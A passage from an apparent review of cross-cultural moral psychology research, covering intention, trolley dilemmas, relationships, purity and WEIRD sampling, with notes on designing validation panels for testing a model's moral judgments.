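In the food stories, intention made little difference in Los Angeles or among the Hadza, but for different reasons. According to Barrett, people in Los Angeles considered eating dog meat more or less neutral whether or not the man knew what he was eating, so they saw no offence to excuse. Hadza participants considered eating snake meat bad even when the man didn't know what it was, so they did not treat ignorance as an excuse.

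Sperber's criticism makes the exact size of each society's effect doubtful, especially the near-zero figure for Yasawa. But it can't explain everything. Yasawans changed their ratings when the man acted in self-defence, so they were not choosing the same point on the scale every time.

A separate study also found an unusual focus on outcomes in Yasawa. McNamara, Willard and colleagues (2019), in *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, compared how indigenous Fijians on Yasawa Island, Fijians of Indian descent and North Americans judged stories that included accidents, deliberate harms and failed attempts. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, report that the indigenous Fijians judged accidents more harshly than the other groups did. The indigenous Fijians' judgments also changed the most when the researchers first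 drew participants' attention to thoughts instead of actions, which led them to give more weight to intention.

Curtin and colleagues note that the indigenous Fijians from Yasawa also judged failed attempts to be somewhat bad. A failed attempt harms nobody, so they were probably objecting to the bad intention. This is better evidence that Yasawans consider mental states than the self-defence story is. They seem to do so less readily than North Americans, perhaps because many Pacific societies discourage people from speculating about what others think.

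### Kinship and liability for accidents

Curtin and colleagues suggest that intention matters less in societies where kinship organises more of social life. They scored each of the ten societies on nine practices, including cousin marriage, clans and extended-family households. Intention had a smaller effect in societies with higher scores. The relationship was strongest for theft, weaker for battery and poisoning, and uncertain for food.

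In the battery cases, people rated deliberate blows similarly whatever their society's kinship score, but those in societies with more intensive kinship judged accidental blows more severely.

Ten societies are too few to establish that kinship causes the differences in how much intention affects moral judgments. Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa had the lowest kinship scores, but they differ from the other eight societies in many other ways. The Sursurunga had one of the two highest scores, yet intention affected their judgments more than half as much as it affected judgments in Los Angeles.

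Curtin and colleagues also searched historical ethnographies of 146 societies for *strict liability*, which means holding people responsible for harm regardless of their intent. Only 38 societies had enough information to classify: 16 clearly had strict liability, 10 were intermediate and 12 did not have it. Most of the cases of strict liability concerned deaths, so they provide little evidence about how people treated theft. In this sample, the estimated link between strict liability and kinship was too imprecise to distinguish from chance.

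Some possible reasons for strict liability would make sense to outsiders. Suppose a man from one clan kills a man from another. The killer's relatives are certain it was an accident, the victim's relatives are certain it was murder, and there is no neutral judge. Basing compensation on the outcome alone may prevent a feud. Someone who accepts this reasoning can defend giving intention little weight in that setting. It would be much harder to defend what an early ethnographer reported of the Nivkh of eastern Siberia, who took revenge on the killer's clan, including newborn children, even when the killing was unintentional.

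### Differences between societies and between acts

Barrett and Saxe argue against ranking whole societies by how much they care about mental states. People everywhere, they say, consider intention in some contexts and disregard it in others. Americans tend to ignore intention when someone breaks a speed limit, and they think accident victims should receive compensation even if nobody meant any harm. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe a similar contrast in Madagascar. People there believe incest brings catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, but the same adults distinguish clearly between killing a neighbour's chicken by accident and killing it on purpose.

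Barrett and Saxe also use the ten-society study's variances, which measure how much something differs from case to case.

| What varies | Variance |
|---|---|
| How severely each society judges each act | 0.64 |
| How much intention counts in each society | 0.26 |
| How much intention counts for each act | 0.25 |
| How much intention counts for a particular act in a particular society | 0.23 |

They compare the first two rows and conclude that context matters about twice as much as society. But the first row does not measure the effect of intention. It would be large if the Hadza condemned eating snake and Angelenos did not object to eating dog, even if intention had the same effect in both places.

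The other three rows support the argument better. The variation in how much intention counts is 0.26 for the society as a whole and 0.48 (0.25 + 0.23) for the part that depends on the act. Knowing only which society a person came from would therefore leave nearly two thirds of the total unexplained. These estimates are rough because they come from four acts and ten societies, and the 0.23 comes from a separate model.

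Intention has an average effect of 1.62 on the model's log-odds scale, which is the fivefold increase in odds. Counting only the variation between societies, about 95% of societies should have an effect within 1.96 × √0.26 ≈ 1.0 of that average. Intention would then multiply the odds by between about 2 and 14 in these societies, so it would matter in almost every society when averaged over acts.

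Adding the variation between acts widens the range to 1.96 × √0.74 ≈ 1.7 on either side of the average. The multiplier for a particular act in a particular society could then be anywhere from about 1 (no effect) to about 27. A feature can therefore be relevant in every society, to different degrees, and still be irrelevant to some acts in some of them.

A validation panel's general statement that intention matters therefore doesn't help much with a specific case. Barrett and Saxe suggest, for example, that people who depend on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything into a shared well. They might excuse an honest mistake about a bag but not about the well. If a model judged the accidental poisoner as severely as the deliberate one, its judgment would then match theirs in this case, whatever they think about accidents in general.

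### Trolley dilemmas in 42 countries

Research on trolley dilemmas has found more agreement. These dilemmas test whether people judge a killing differently when the death is a means of saving others rather than a side effect, and when the killer uses physical force. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed 70,000 responses to three classic versions on the Moral Machine website. In each version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a man sacrifices one person.

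| Dilemma | How the one person dies | Is the death a means? | Physical force? | Average acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | The man diverts the trolley onto a side track | No | No | 81% |
| Loop | The side track leads back to the five, but the person's body stops the trolley | Arguably | No | 72% |
| Footbridge | The man pushes the person off a bridge to stop the trolley | Yes | Yes | 51% |

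In all 42 countries, acceptance was highest for Switch, lower for Loop and lowest for Footbridge. The drop from Switch to Loop was small and seemed similar everywhere. The drop from Loop to Footbridge was about twice as large and varied more between countries, which suggests that people in different countries give different weight to pushing someone to his death.

Countries also differed in how willing people were to sacrifice anyone at all, which is separate from how much weight they gave a feature. If acceptance falls from 90% in Switch to 60% in Footbridge in one country, and from 70% to 40% in another, the change in the dilemma lowers acceptance by 30 points in both, but the majority changes its verdict only in the second. In Vietnam, for instance, more than 60% of participants would push the man, so most favoured the sacrifice in both dilemmas.

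People were more willing to sacrifice someone in countries with more *relational mobility*, which is how easily people can form new relationships and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, the correlation was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge. Awad and colleagues suggest that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, which would do them more harm in a society where friends are hard to replace. This is plausible, but the evidence that people distrust those who endorse the sacrifice comes from Western countries, where relational mobility is high. The trend also depends mostly on a handful of Asian countries.

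Like the visitors who judged the car dilemmas, these participants seem to have been mostly male, young and college-educated. The agreement on the order of the three dilemmas therefore comes from a fairly similar group of internet users.

Footbridge also differs from Switch in two ways at once, because the man both uses physical force and makes the death a means. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) studied force and intention across 45 countries, grouped into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters, in *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*. They found that physical force made the sacrifice less acceptable in all three clusters. They also tested whether force matters more when the killer intends the death as a means. For the Eastern and Southern clusters, the answer depended on which participants they excluded, so it remains open whether people there combine the two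 features in the same way. They found no strong link between these judgments and how individualist or collectivist a country is.

### What people would do and what others would accept

Differences between countries can also depend on what participants are asked. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, gave versions of Switch and Footbridge to 94 English and 94 Chinese participants. For each dilemma, participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice morally acceptable, and then how likely they themselves would be to carry it out.

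The Chinese and English participants made similar estimates of what other people would accept, and both groups said they were less likely to act than those estimates would suggest. But the gap was larger among the Chinese participants, who were more reluctant than the English participants to pull the switch and about equally reluctant to push the man.

Jiang and Harvey think that the Chinese participants may have cared more about the people who would disapprove, but they did not measure this concern, and the differences were small. The English participants were also older, with an average age of 40 compared with 27 for the Chinese. Still, the two populations on a validation panel might agree when asked "Would most people accept this?" but disagree when asked "Would you do it?"

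A refusal to act is also ambiguous. Gawronski and Ng (2024) explain in *Beyond Trolleyology* that someone who refuses to pull the switch may care strongly about the rule against killing, care less about saving the larger number, or simply prefer not to intervene. They suggest comparing Footbridge with a case in which a man is about to fall in front of the trolley and a bystander could grab his arm. Someone who follows the rule against killing might refuse to push but save the falling man, while someone who prefers not to intervene would do nothing in either case. Both would give the same answers in the usual trolley dilemmas, so a country's lower rate of approval for acting doesn't show which consideration has more weight there.

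### Trolley dilemmas in small communities

The agreement is less certain outside internet samples. *Small-scale utilitarianism* (Winking and Koster, 2021) presented trolley dilemmas in an indigenous Mayangna and Miskito village of about 350 people in Nicaragua. It also used versions that replaced the trolley with a cattle stampede heading for five men. In one version, a man could close a gate and turn the cattle towards one person instead. In another, he could stop them by pushing someone into an opening in the fence. Of the villagers asked what they would do, 94% said they would close the gate and 62% said they would push the person. But in a later study, 120 villagers rated the man's decision on a five-point scale, and the averages were 3.68 for the gate and 3.44 for the push. That difference could easily be due to chance. For the trolley versions, the ratings were almost identical.

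Local circumstances can change how people understand a dilemma. Winking and Koster describe a study of the Yali in Papua, Indonesia, who rarely agreed to sacrifice one person to save five. The researchers who ran it thought that many participants feared revenge from the victim's family. If so, the Yali may have refused because they expected the sacrifice to lead to more deaths, which the story didn't mention, rather than because they were following a rule against killing.

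The difference between acting and failing to act may be a better candidate for a feature that some communities do not treat as relevant. Many people in industrialised countries think it worse to cause a death than to allow one. Winking and Koster asked Nicaraguan villagers about a man who calls someone into the path of a truck to save five others, and about a man who stays silent while someone walks into it. The villagers rated the two about equally, and did the same in a version with a stampede. The study had an 86% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference but could have missed a small one. An earlier study of a Maya community in Mexico also found no difference between the two, although the Maya participants considered both bad and the Nicaraguan villagers considered both good.

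Social closeness may be part of the explanation. Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron found in 1996 that participants judged harmful actions more severely than harmful failures to act when the people involved were strangers, but not when they were friends. In a village where everyone knows everyone else, people may imagine the characters in any story as neighbours.

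## Relationship, rank, distance and purity across societies

How people judge an act in a story can depend on the characters' relationship and rank, and on where and when the act happens. The same relationship can make one wrong seem worse and another seem milder. Researchers have found such effects in nearly every society they have studied, and societies differ mainly in how large the effects are. People may disagree more about purity. In some communities, most people condemn acts that they consider harmless but disgusting or disrespectful, while most university students in the same city do not.

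### Duties to friends and family

In 1992, Joan Miller and David Bersoff gave people in India and the United States a dilemma about a man who loses his train ticket while taking the ring to a friend's wedding. He has tried everything else, and must either steal a ticket from a rich man or miss the train and fail his friend. Ren, Su and colleagues (2016) report in *Culture and Unmerited Authorship Credit* that the Indian participants were more likely to put the friend first, while the Americans were more likely to uphold the rule against stealing.

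The dilemma compares the weights of two reasons, so an American who refuses to steal may still think that friendship matters a great deal.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, asked people to judge someone who had wronged them personally. In the first of three studies, 454 Chinese adults each read eight stories about either a parent, a superior, a colleague or a salesperson, assigned at random. In one story, you do 80% of the work on a job and the other person gives you only half of the pay. On a scale where 7 meant "very immoral", the average rating was 4.86 for parents, 5.06 for colleagues, 5.25 for superiors and 5.50 for salespeople. Only the gap between parents and salespeople, about 0.65 standard deviations, was statistically significant.

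People can give reasons for this leniency. The study draws on Tage Rai and Alan Fiske's theory that different relationships have different moral standards. Families pool what they have, whereas traders expect payment in proportion to work. An equal split of the pay is therefore fair by the family standard but not by the traders' standard.

The second study shows that leniency toward parents has limits. In it, 236 Chinese students rated 24 wrongs of five kinds. The table gives the average ratings for two of them.

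| Wrongdoer | Unfairness, such as eating more than an equal share | Disloyalty, such as not defending you when others turn on you |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 4.76 | 5.36 |
| Superior | 5.15 | 5.21 |
| Colleague | 5.14 | 5.11 |
| Salesperson | 5.29 | 4.83 |

The students judged a parent 0.53 points more leniently than a salesperson for being unfair, but 0.53 points more harshly for being disloyal. Averaging the unfairness and disloyalty scores gives 5.06 for both parents and salespeople, which hides these differences. Across all 24 wrongs, superiors (5.61) and parents (5.37) differed by only 0.24 points.

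In the third study, 273 Americans and 301 Chinese people rated the same wrongs in all four relationships. The Chinese participants judged superiors, colleagues and salespeople more harshly than the Americans did, while the Americans judged parents more harshly. This difference in pattern accounted for about 8% of the variation left after setting aside the other effects in the analysis (partial η² = 0.08). The overall effect of relationship in the second study had a partial η² of 0.077.

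A general Chinese tendency to give harsher ratings can't explain this pattern, because it would have made the ratings of parents harsher too. But the Americans averaged 44 years old and the Chinese participants 28, and people may well judge their parents differently at those ages. The paper also reports the same confidence interval for the second and third studies, which is probably a mistake because one used a 7-point scale and the other a 100-point scale. Ding and colleagues conclude that relationships influence Chinese judgments more than American ones, which would be a difference in how much weight people give relationships.

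### Rank within the family

Participants in the Moral Machine preferred to save executives over homeless people. Rank can also affect whose wishes people think should prevail. In *Moral Development in Culture*, the developmental psychologist Cecilia Wainryb describes studies of family conflicts among the Druze of northern Israel, whose families give husbands and fathers authority over wives and daughters. In some conflicts, a man objected to what his wife or daughter wanted to do, and in others she objected to what he wanted.

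When the man objected, participants said the woman should give way and talked about duties and roles. When she objected, they said she should not interfere with his decisions and talked about his freedom to choose. Both men and women gave these answers. The Druze treat rank as relevant by the definition used here, because swapping who objects changes who they expect to yield.

However, most of the women and girls also said that the man's demands were unfair. They expected that a wife or daughter who refused might face divorce, violence or being thrown out of the house. Some of them may have advised her to give way because of these risks, rather than because they thought the man had a right to obedience. Rank could therefore change a participant's answer to "What should she do?" without changing her answer to "Is his demand fair?"

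### Wrongs that are distant or officially approved

Setting a story in another country or century may look like a harmless edit. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, tested whether people condemn a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if an authority approves of it. They interviewed 237 adults among the Tsimane, Shuar, Yasawans, Karo Batak and Sursurunga, in the Ukrainian village of Storozhnitsa, and in urban California. Each person heard seven stories about serious wrongs:

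- stealing a stranger's money
- beating a wife without provocation
- injuring a friend in return for an accidental injury
- cheating a stranger in a market
- spreading a false rumour that a rival is a thief
- bribing a witness so that an innocent person is punished
- rape

Participants first rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again supposing that a local authority had said it was "not bad", that it had happened long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society. The analysis included only acts that the participant had initially rated bad or extremely bad, which were about 95% of the total.

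In all seven societies, people judged the acts less severely when they were long ago or far away. Approval by an authority had a significant effect in only four. In the other three, including Yasawa, the ratings moved in the same direction, but by too little to rule out chance. The Ukrainian villagers changed their ratings the most and the Yasawans the least, with the Californians in between. Yasawans also hardly changed their ratings in response to intention in the study of ten societies, so the way they use rating scales may partly explain why their ratings changed so little here.

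The size of the effect also depended on which wrongful act people were judging. Ratings of cheating a stranger were among those that changed least for the Shuar and the Ukrainian villagers, but among those that changed most in Yasawa, California and the Tsimane communities.

These results may partly reflect the method. Someone who starts at "extremely bad" can only move toward a milder rating, so random changes in answers would look like leniency. But random changes would also have affected the authority question, where the change was not significant in three societies.

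Participants may have been reporting what people in the other place or time would think, which is harder to rule out. Fessler and colleagues consider this unlikely. They argue that people often idealise the past, so taking the view of past generations should not have softened the ratings. They also argue that it should have affected every story about equally. The second argument is weak, because someone might easily believe that people long ago tolerated wife-beating but not theft. The question about distance also moved the act to another society, so it changed the local customs along with the location.

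Local customs can give a reason for leniency that distance alone does not. A man who grew up where everyone considered wife-beating normal may be less to blame than one who knew better, though his wife suffers just as much. To separate the effect of custom from that of distance, a test could pair a nearby case with one a thousand miles away and state that people there condemn the act just as strongly.

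### Is all morality about harm?

Fessler and colleagues were testing a prediction from the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel, who divides social rules into three domains. Moral rules protect people's welfare and rights, conventions such as school uniforms help a particular community run smoothly, and personal matters are for each individual to decide. According to Turiel, even young children understand that pushing someone off a swing hurts, so they consider it wrong in every country and even if adults allow it. The results from the seven societies are evidence against the idea that moral condemnation is equally strong everywhere. They are weaker evidence against the idea that harmful acts are wrong everywhere, since participants generally still considered the distant acts bad.

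The anthropologist Richard Shweder challenged the boundary between morality and convention. In 1987, Shweder, Manamohan Mahapatra and Joan Miller compared Americans with Brahmins and members of low castes in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar. They asked about 39 practices, including rules about food, clothing and the roles of men and women. Americans treated some of these rules as conventions, but all the Indian groups treated them as universal moral obligations.

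Shweder later distinguished three kinds of moral thinking. An ethics of autonomy concerns harm, rights and justice. An ethics of community concerns duty, respect and one's role in a group. An ethics of divinity concerns purity and avoiding anything that degrades the soul. In *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, Bentahila, Fontaine and Pennequin (2021) conclude that Turiel limits the moral domain to the first of these and so mistakes the values that Westerners favour for the whole of morality.

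### The widow who eats fish

Turiel, Melanie Killen and Charles Helwig replied that the Indians and Americans might share the same moral principles. One of Shweder's examples was the rule in Bhubaneswar that widows must not eat fish. To Americans this sounds like an arbitrary custom. But people in the town believed that fish stimulates sexual appetite, and that a widow who ate it would act on her desires and offend the spirit of her dead husband. Their reasoning could run as follows:

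1. It is wrong to insult one's husband or wife.
2. A widow who eats fish will end up insulting her husband.
3. Therefore it is wrong for a widow to eat fish.

An American can accept the first step and still reject the conclusion, because he doesn't believe the second.

Suppose a pair of test cases differs only in whether a widow eats rice or fish for dinner, and an American panel calls the difference irrelevant. A model that condemns her only for eating fish will look inconsistent, even if the panel shares every relevant moral principle with the people of Bhubaneswar. To find out whether the panel does, the test-maker could ask its members to suppose that eating fish really has the consequences people in Bhubaneswar believe it has. If they then condemn the widow, they disagree with Bhubaneswar only about the facts, but if they still see nothing wrong, at least part of the disagreement is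 moral.

When people disagree only about facts, a test can state those facts in both versions of the case. If a model's judgment still changes between versions, the change is harder to justify. But stating more facts won't settle a disagreement over principle. A difference in moral judgment that depends on a factual belief is only as defensible as that belief. Researchers could test whether eating fish increases sexual appetite, but they have no obvious way to test whether a dead husband is offended.

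But Turiel's reply makes the theory that morality is about harm very hard to refute, because if harm to spirits counts, almost any condemned act can count as harmful. People may also believe an act is harmful because they already condemn it. Goyal, Morris and Savani (2023) report in *Spheres of Immanent Justice* that sacred violations lead people to expect cosmic punishment. People might condemn an act because they fear such punishment, or they might expect the punishment because they already think the act is wrong.

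### Harmless acts in Brazil and the United States

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) tested the reply in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* by asking people directly whether each act hurt anyone. They interviewed 180 adults and 180 children in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Recife in the poor northeast and Porto Alegre in the wealthier south. Half of the participants in each city had high socioeconomic status and half had low. The high-status adults were university students.

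The stories described private acts meant to be offensive but harmless. A woman cuts up an old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces. A son promises his dying mother that he will visit her grave every week, then breaks the promise. A family eats its dog after a car kills it. A brother and sister kiss passionately in secret. Adults also heard about a man who has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it.

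Haidt and colleagues asked participants whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother them, whether someone should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be all right for another country to have such a custom. Participants who said the custom would be bad or wrong anywhere were treating the act as a universal wrong. The table shows how often adults did so, first for all answers and then only where they had said the act hurt nobody but would bother them.

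| City and status | Universal wrong, all answers | Universal wrong, harmless but bothersome cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recife, low | 70% | 76% |
| Recife, high | 26% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, low | 64% | 79% |
| Porto Alegre, high | 29% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, low | 63% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, high | 14% | 10% |

The percentages in the last column would be close to zero if people moralised these acts only because they believed the acts caused some harm, but they are 60% or more for low-status adults. The groups also did not differ significantly in how often they thought that someone was hurt. Differing beliefs about harm therefore don't explain much of the disagreement about these stories, although they may still explain the rule about widows and fish.

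Social status made far more difference than nationality. People of high and low status in the same city differed by 35 to 49 points, while people of similar status in different cities differed by at most 15. Haidt later wrote on his website that variation by social class was much greater than variation between Brazil and the United States. Among children, the city mattered more. High-status children in Recife treated 82% of the acts as universal wrongs, compared with 25% in Philadelphia.

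The "status" comparison here combines several differences between the groups. In Philadelphia, all of the low-status participants were Black and all of the high-status ones were White. The interviewers found the low-status adults outside a McDonald's and the high-status adults on a university campus. Race cannot explain the similar gap in Porto Alegre, where everyone was White, but education might.

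The harm question isn't perfect either. A participant who says that nobody was hurt may mean only that nobody in the story was hurt, and may still believe that such acts weaken families or anger God. Others may invent a harm to justify how they already feel. For example, one child condemned the woman with the flag, then hesitantly suggested that the pieces might clog the drain.

Haidt and colleagues also argue that feelings predicted judgment better than perceived harm did in the groups that moralised most. In those groups, being bothered by an act matched calling it universally wrong in 70% of cases, while seeing harm in it matched in only 56%. But these participants were bothered by many of the acts and condemned most of them, so the two answers would often match by chance. Using round figures close to the reported rates, suppose that they were bothered by 70% of the acts, saw harm in 40%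 and condemned 75%. If the answers were unrelated, the expected matches would be

- bothered and condemned, or neither: 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 60%
- harmful and condemned, or neither: 0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 45%

Both actual rates are about ten points above chance, so this comparison gives little reason to think feelings were the better predictor. The answers from people who saw no harm are much stronger evidence.

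Participants rarely mentioned purity when explaining their judgments. Only 12% of the adults' explanations used the language of divinity, which was common only for the chicken story. Low-status adults more often appealed to duty, respect and relationships, or just stated the rule, as in "Because it's wrong to eat your dog." In *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism*, Jensen drew on interviews with 80 people in India and the United States and found that in both countries orthodox participants reasoned more in terms of divinity and progressive participants more in terms of autonomy. An Indian progressive on a validation panel may therefore be a poor guide to how orthodox Indians would judge an impure act.

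### Asking people what they consider relevant

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire is based on a theory that extends Shweder's three ethics into five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In one half of the questionnaire, people rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from "not at all relevant" to "extremely relevant". These considerations include whether someone suffered emotionally, whether someone betrayed their group and whether someone did something disgusting. In the other half, people rate how far they agree with moral statements.

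Jesse Graham and colleagues gave questions about these concerns to about 34,000 people around the world. Ren and colleagues report that participants in East and South Asia endorsed loyalty more than Americans did, and Bentahila and colleagues add that Eastern participants also scored higher on purity than Western ones. Leaving aside whether the scores are comparable between countries, they are a quick way to find considerations a panel might overlook. If purity scored high in one region, a test-maker would have a reason to ask people there before calling a disgusting detail irrelevant.

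The relevance items measure what people say they consider, which may differ from what changes their verdicts. Fessler and colleagues note that people in many of the societies they studied seem to endorse moral rules that apply everywhere in everyday conversation. But their participants condemned distant wrongs less. The table uses the wallet case and the Moral Machine dilemmas to show how one person's results on the two measures can agree or disagree.

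| | Says the feature should matter | Says the feature should not matter |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes | Excuses the woman only if the wallet is her brother's, and defends the exception | Wants cars to treat men and women equally, but saves the woman when forced to choose |
| Verdict stays the same | Thinks kinship counts a little, but condemns the woman either way | Ignores the colour of the man's shirt |

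The relevance items don't describe a particular case or specify which way a consideration counts. The Chinese students in Ding and colleagues' second study were more lenient toward unfair parents and harsher toward disloyal ones. They might all have rated whether the wrongdoer is your parent as highly relevant, but that rating would not show either difference. Someone could also consider respect for authority extremely relevant and still judge a theft no less harshly after a chief calls it "not bad".

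Changed verdicts show the direction and size of an effect in a particular case, but not whether people would endorse that effect. Asking for an explanation helps, although people sometimes make one up, as the boy who worried about the drain did.

Asking a validation panel "Should this feature matter?" measures only stated relevance. Test-makers could also measure how the feature affects the panel's own judgments by splitting the members at random into two halves and giving each half a different version of the case. They should do this before asking whether the feature matters, since someone who has just called kinship irrelevant may be reluctant to excuse a sister because she is family.

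## Who gets sampled and whether their answers can be compared

Test-makers can consult the psychological literature to learn whether a feature matters to people, but most of it describes people in a few rich countries. When researchers have asked people elsewhere the same question, it may not have measured the same thing.

### The WEIRD argument

The term WEIRD comes from *The weirdest people in the world?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010), which begins with an analysis of leading psychology journals from 2003 to 2007. In those journals, 68% of participants came from the United States and 96% from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. In the main journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted entirely of psychology undergraduates.

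A narrow sample does little harm if people are much the same everywhere, and limited harm if the people sampled are near the middle of the human range, because the results will then be roughly right for most others. Henrich and colleagues argued that researchers could not count on either condition. On many of the tasks they reviewed, WEIRD participants were at or near one end of the range.

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. American undergraduates were the most strongly affected of 16 societies, seeing the lines as equal only when one was about a fifth longer than the other. San foragers in the Kalahari were not fooled at all. In the Dictator Game, one person decides how much of a sum of money to share with an anonymous stranger. Americans gave the most of 15 societies, nearly twice as much as the Hadza or the Tsimane.

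Other experiments produced qualitatively different results when researchers repeated them in other countries. In one game, students in Zurich would pay to punish people who contributed too little to a shared fund, and this kept everyone contributing. A later study repeated the game with students in many countries. In about half of the samples, many participants also paid to punish people who had contributed more than the punishers themselves, and cooperation no longer improved.

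The review's moral example is Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, which ranks reasoning from abstract principles of justice and rights highest. An analysis of studies from 27 countries found this reasoning in every Western urban sample but in no small-scale society. Education alone doesn't explain the gap, since academics at Kuwait University scored below the usual level for Western adults.

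However, Kohlberg's scoring favours people who talk about rights. Someone who reasons carefully from the duties of a son or a village elder will get a lower score, so these results are better evidence that people give different reasons than that their reasoning is less developed. The interview method matters too. As Bentahila and colleagues report, the theory's prediction that people pass through the stages in a fixed order held up well when researchers adapted the stories and interviewed people in their own language.

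Henrich and colleagues could review only existing comparisons, and researchers may be more likely to repeat an experiment abroad when they expect a different result. The review also lists similarities. For example, people in countries where some participants punished generous contributors were about as willing as people elsewhere to punish stingy ones. *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?* (Baumard and Sperber, 2010) agrees that psychologists recruit too narrowly, but suggests that results from economic games may vary because people interpret the games differently. The evidence that samples are narrow is therefore stronger than the evidence that WEIRD people are unusual in general.

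### Has sampling broadened?

Sampling has changed slowly. In the journal *Psychological Science*, 10% of samples came from non-Western countries in both 2014 and 2017. Awad (2025), in *Digital pathways beyond Western-centric participants*, found that the share was 9% in the first three months of 2023. That figure comes from only 69 samples, so the small difference is not good evidence of a decline.

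Samples in British journals come from a somewhat wider range of countries. Petrutiu, Birney and colleagues (2026) examined 1,293 samples from articles published in five of these journals between 2021 and 2023 in *WEIRD but Also Inconsistent*. Western countries supplied 67.6% of the samples and the rest of the world 18.6%, with only 1.2% from Africa. The articles did not give the country for another 13.1%. Petrutiu and colleagues suspect that many of these were Western too, which could bring the Western share to about 80%.

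According to *Changes in methodological study characteristics in psychology between 2010-2021*, psychology research now comes from a less WEIRD set of countries, mostly because Chinese psychologists publish much more than they used to. Research from Africa and Latin America is still scarce. The analysis covers where studies came from, so it is only indirect evidence about who took part in them.

Adding countries doesn't always add much variety, because surveys in English tend to reach more educated people in places where English is a second language.

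### Measuring cultural distance

The labels "Western" and "non-Western" give little information about how different countries are. In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) measured the cultural distance between countries with a statistic that biologists use to compare the genes of two populations. They applied it to World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries, on subjects such as religion, family, work and politics.

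For one question, the distance between two countries is

F<sub>ST</sub> = (H<sub>T</sub> − H<sub>g</sub>) / H<sub>T</sub>

where H<sub>T</sub> is the chance that two people drawn at random from the combined population give different answers, and H<sub>g</sub> is the chance that two people from the same country do. Suppose that a third of people in one country answer yes, compared with two thirds in another country of the same size. Two people from the same country will disagree 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 44% of the time. In the combined population, half of the people answer yes, so two people will disagree 50% of the time. The distance is (0.50 − 0.44) / 0.50, or about 0.11. It would be 0 if both countries had the same mix of answers and 1 if everyone in one country said yes and everyone in the other said no.

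The overall distance combines many questions. The table gives some of the results.

| Country | Distance from the United States | Distance from China |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.026 | 0.135 |
| Great Britain | 0.046 | 0.172 |
| India | 0.093 | 0.106 |
| Colombia | 0.102 | 0.182 |
| Japan | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| Sweden | 0.115 | 0.186 |
| China | 0.150 | – |
| Egypt | 0.234 | 0.186 |

Sweden is as culturally distant from the United States as Japan is, although psychologists usually count only Japan as a cross-cultural comparison. Countries at similar distances from the United States can also be very different from each other. Sweden and Colombia are farther apart (0.261) than the United States is from any other country in the study. Test-makers recruiting a panel should therefore check how far its members' countries are from one another as well as from the United States.

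Some countries also vary a lot from region to region. The average distance between regions is 0.01 in the United States, 0.05 in China and 0.11 in India. Two Indian regions are, on average, about as far apart as the United States and Japan, so a panel drawn only from Delhi could miss much of India's variation.

Cultural distance has had mixed success in predicting differences in experimental results. Researchers in the Many Labs 2 project repeated 28 psychology experiments in 36 countries and territories and found little difference between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* describes a re-analysis that used distance from the United States instead of dividing the samples into two groups. The new measure did not substantially change the result, though the samples varied little culturally and the project had little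 power to detect cultural differences. These results are a reason not to assume that any particular finding will differ across cultures.

### Variation within and between countries

Researchers often describe how much people's answers depend on their country with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

ICC = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

Suppose people in three countries rate the woman who borrowed from the wallet on a scale from 0 ("not wrong at all") to 100 ("extremely wrong"). The country averages are 40, 50 and 60, so the variance between countries is (10² + 0² + 10²) / 3 ≈ 67. Within each country, the standard deviation is 25, so the variance is 25² = 625. The ICC is 67 / (67 + 625), or about 0.10.

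In this example, the harshest and most lenient countries are 20 points apart. But if the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the lenient country will give a harsher rating than one from the harsh country about 29% of the time.

Published figures are in this range. The closest to an estimate for moral values comes from the survey of 67 countries by Elbæk and colleagues, in which differences between countries account for 4% to 12% of the variation in four moral measures. Milfont, Thomson and Yuki (2020), in *Does relational mobility vary across national regions?*, report an ICC of 0.09 (9% of the variation) across 39 societies for relational mobility, the trait associated with people's willingness to sacrifice someone in trolley dilemmas. They also surveyed 7,343 people across all 27 Brazilian states and found almost no difference between states, so nearly all the variation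 within Brazil was between individuals.

Random measurement error makes the between-country share of variance look smaller because it adds to the variation within countries. If half of the within-country variance in the wallet example were noise, removing it would raise the ICC from 0.10 to about 0.18.

When the share of variance between countries is small, a person's country is a poor guide to their answer, and a large, varied panel from one country will probably include people on both sides of many disputes. The majorities in two countries can still reach opposite verdicts. If 60% of people condemn the woman in one country and 40% do in another of the same size, the share of variance between the countries is 0.1² / (0.5 × 0.5) = 4%. In groups A and B from the first wallet example, 80% and 30% condemned her for using her brother's money. The same calculation gives 25%, which leaves three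 quarters of the variation within the groups.

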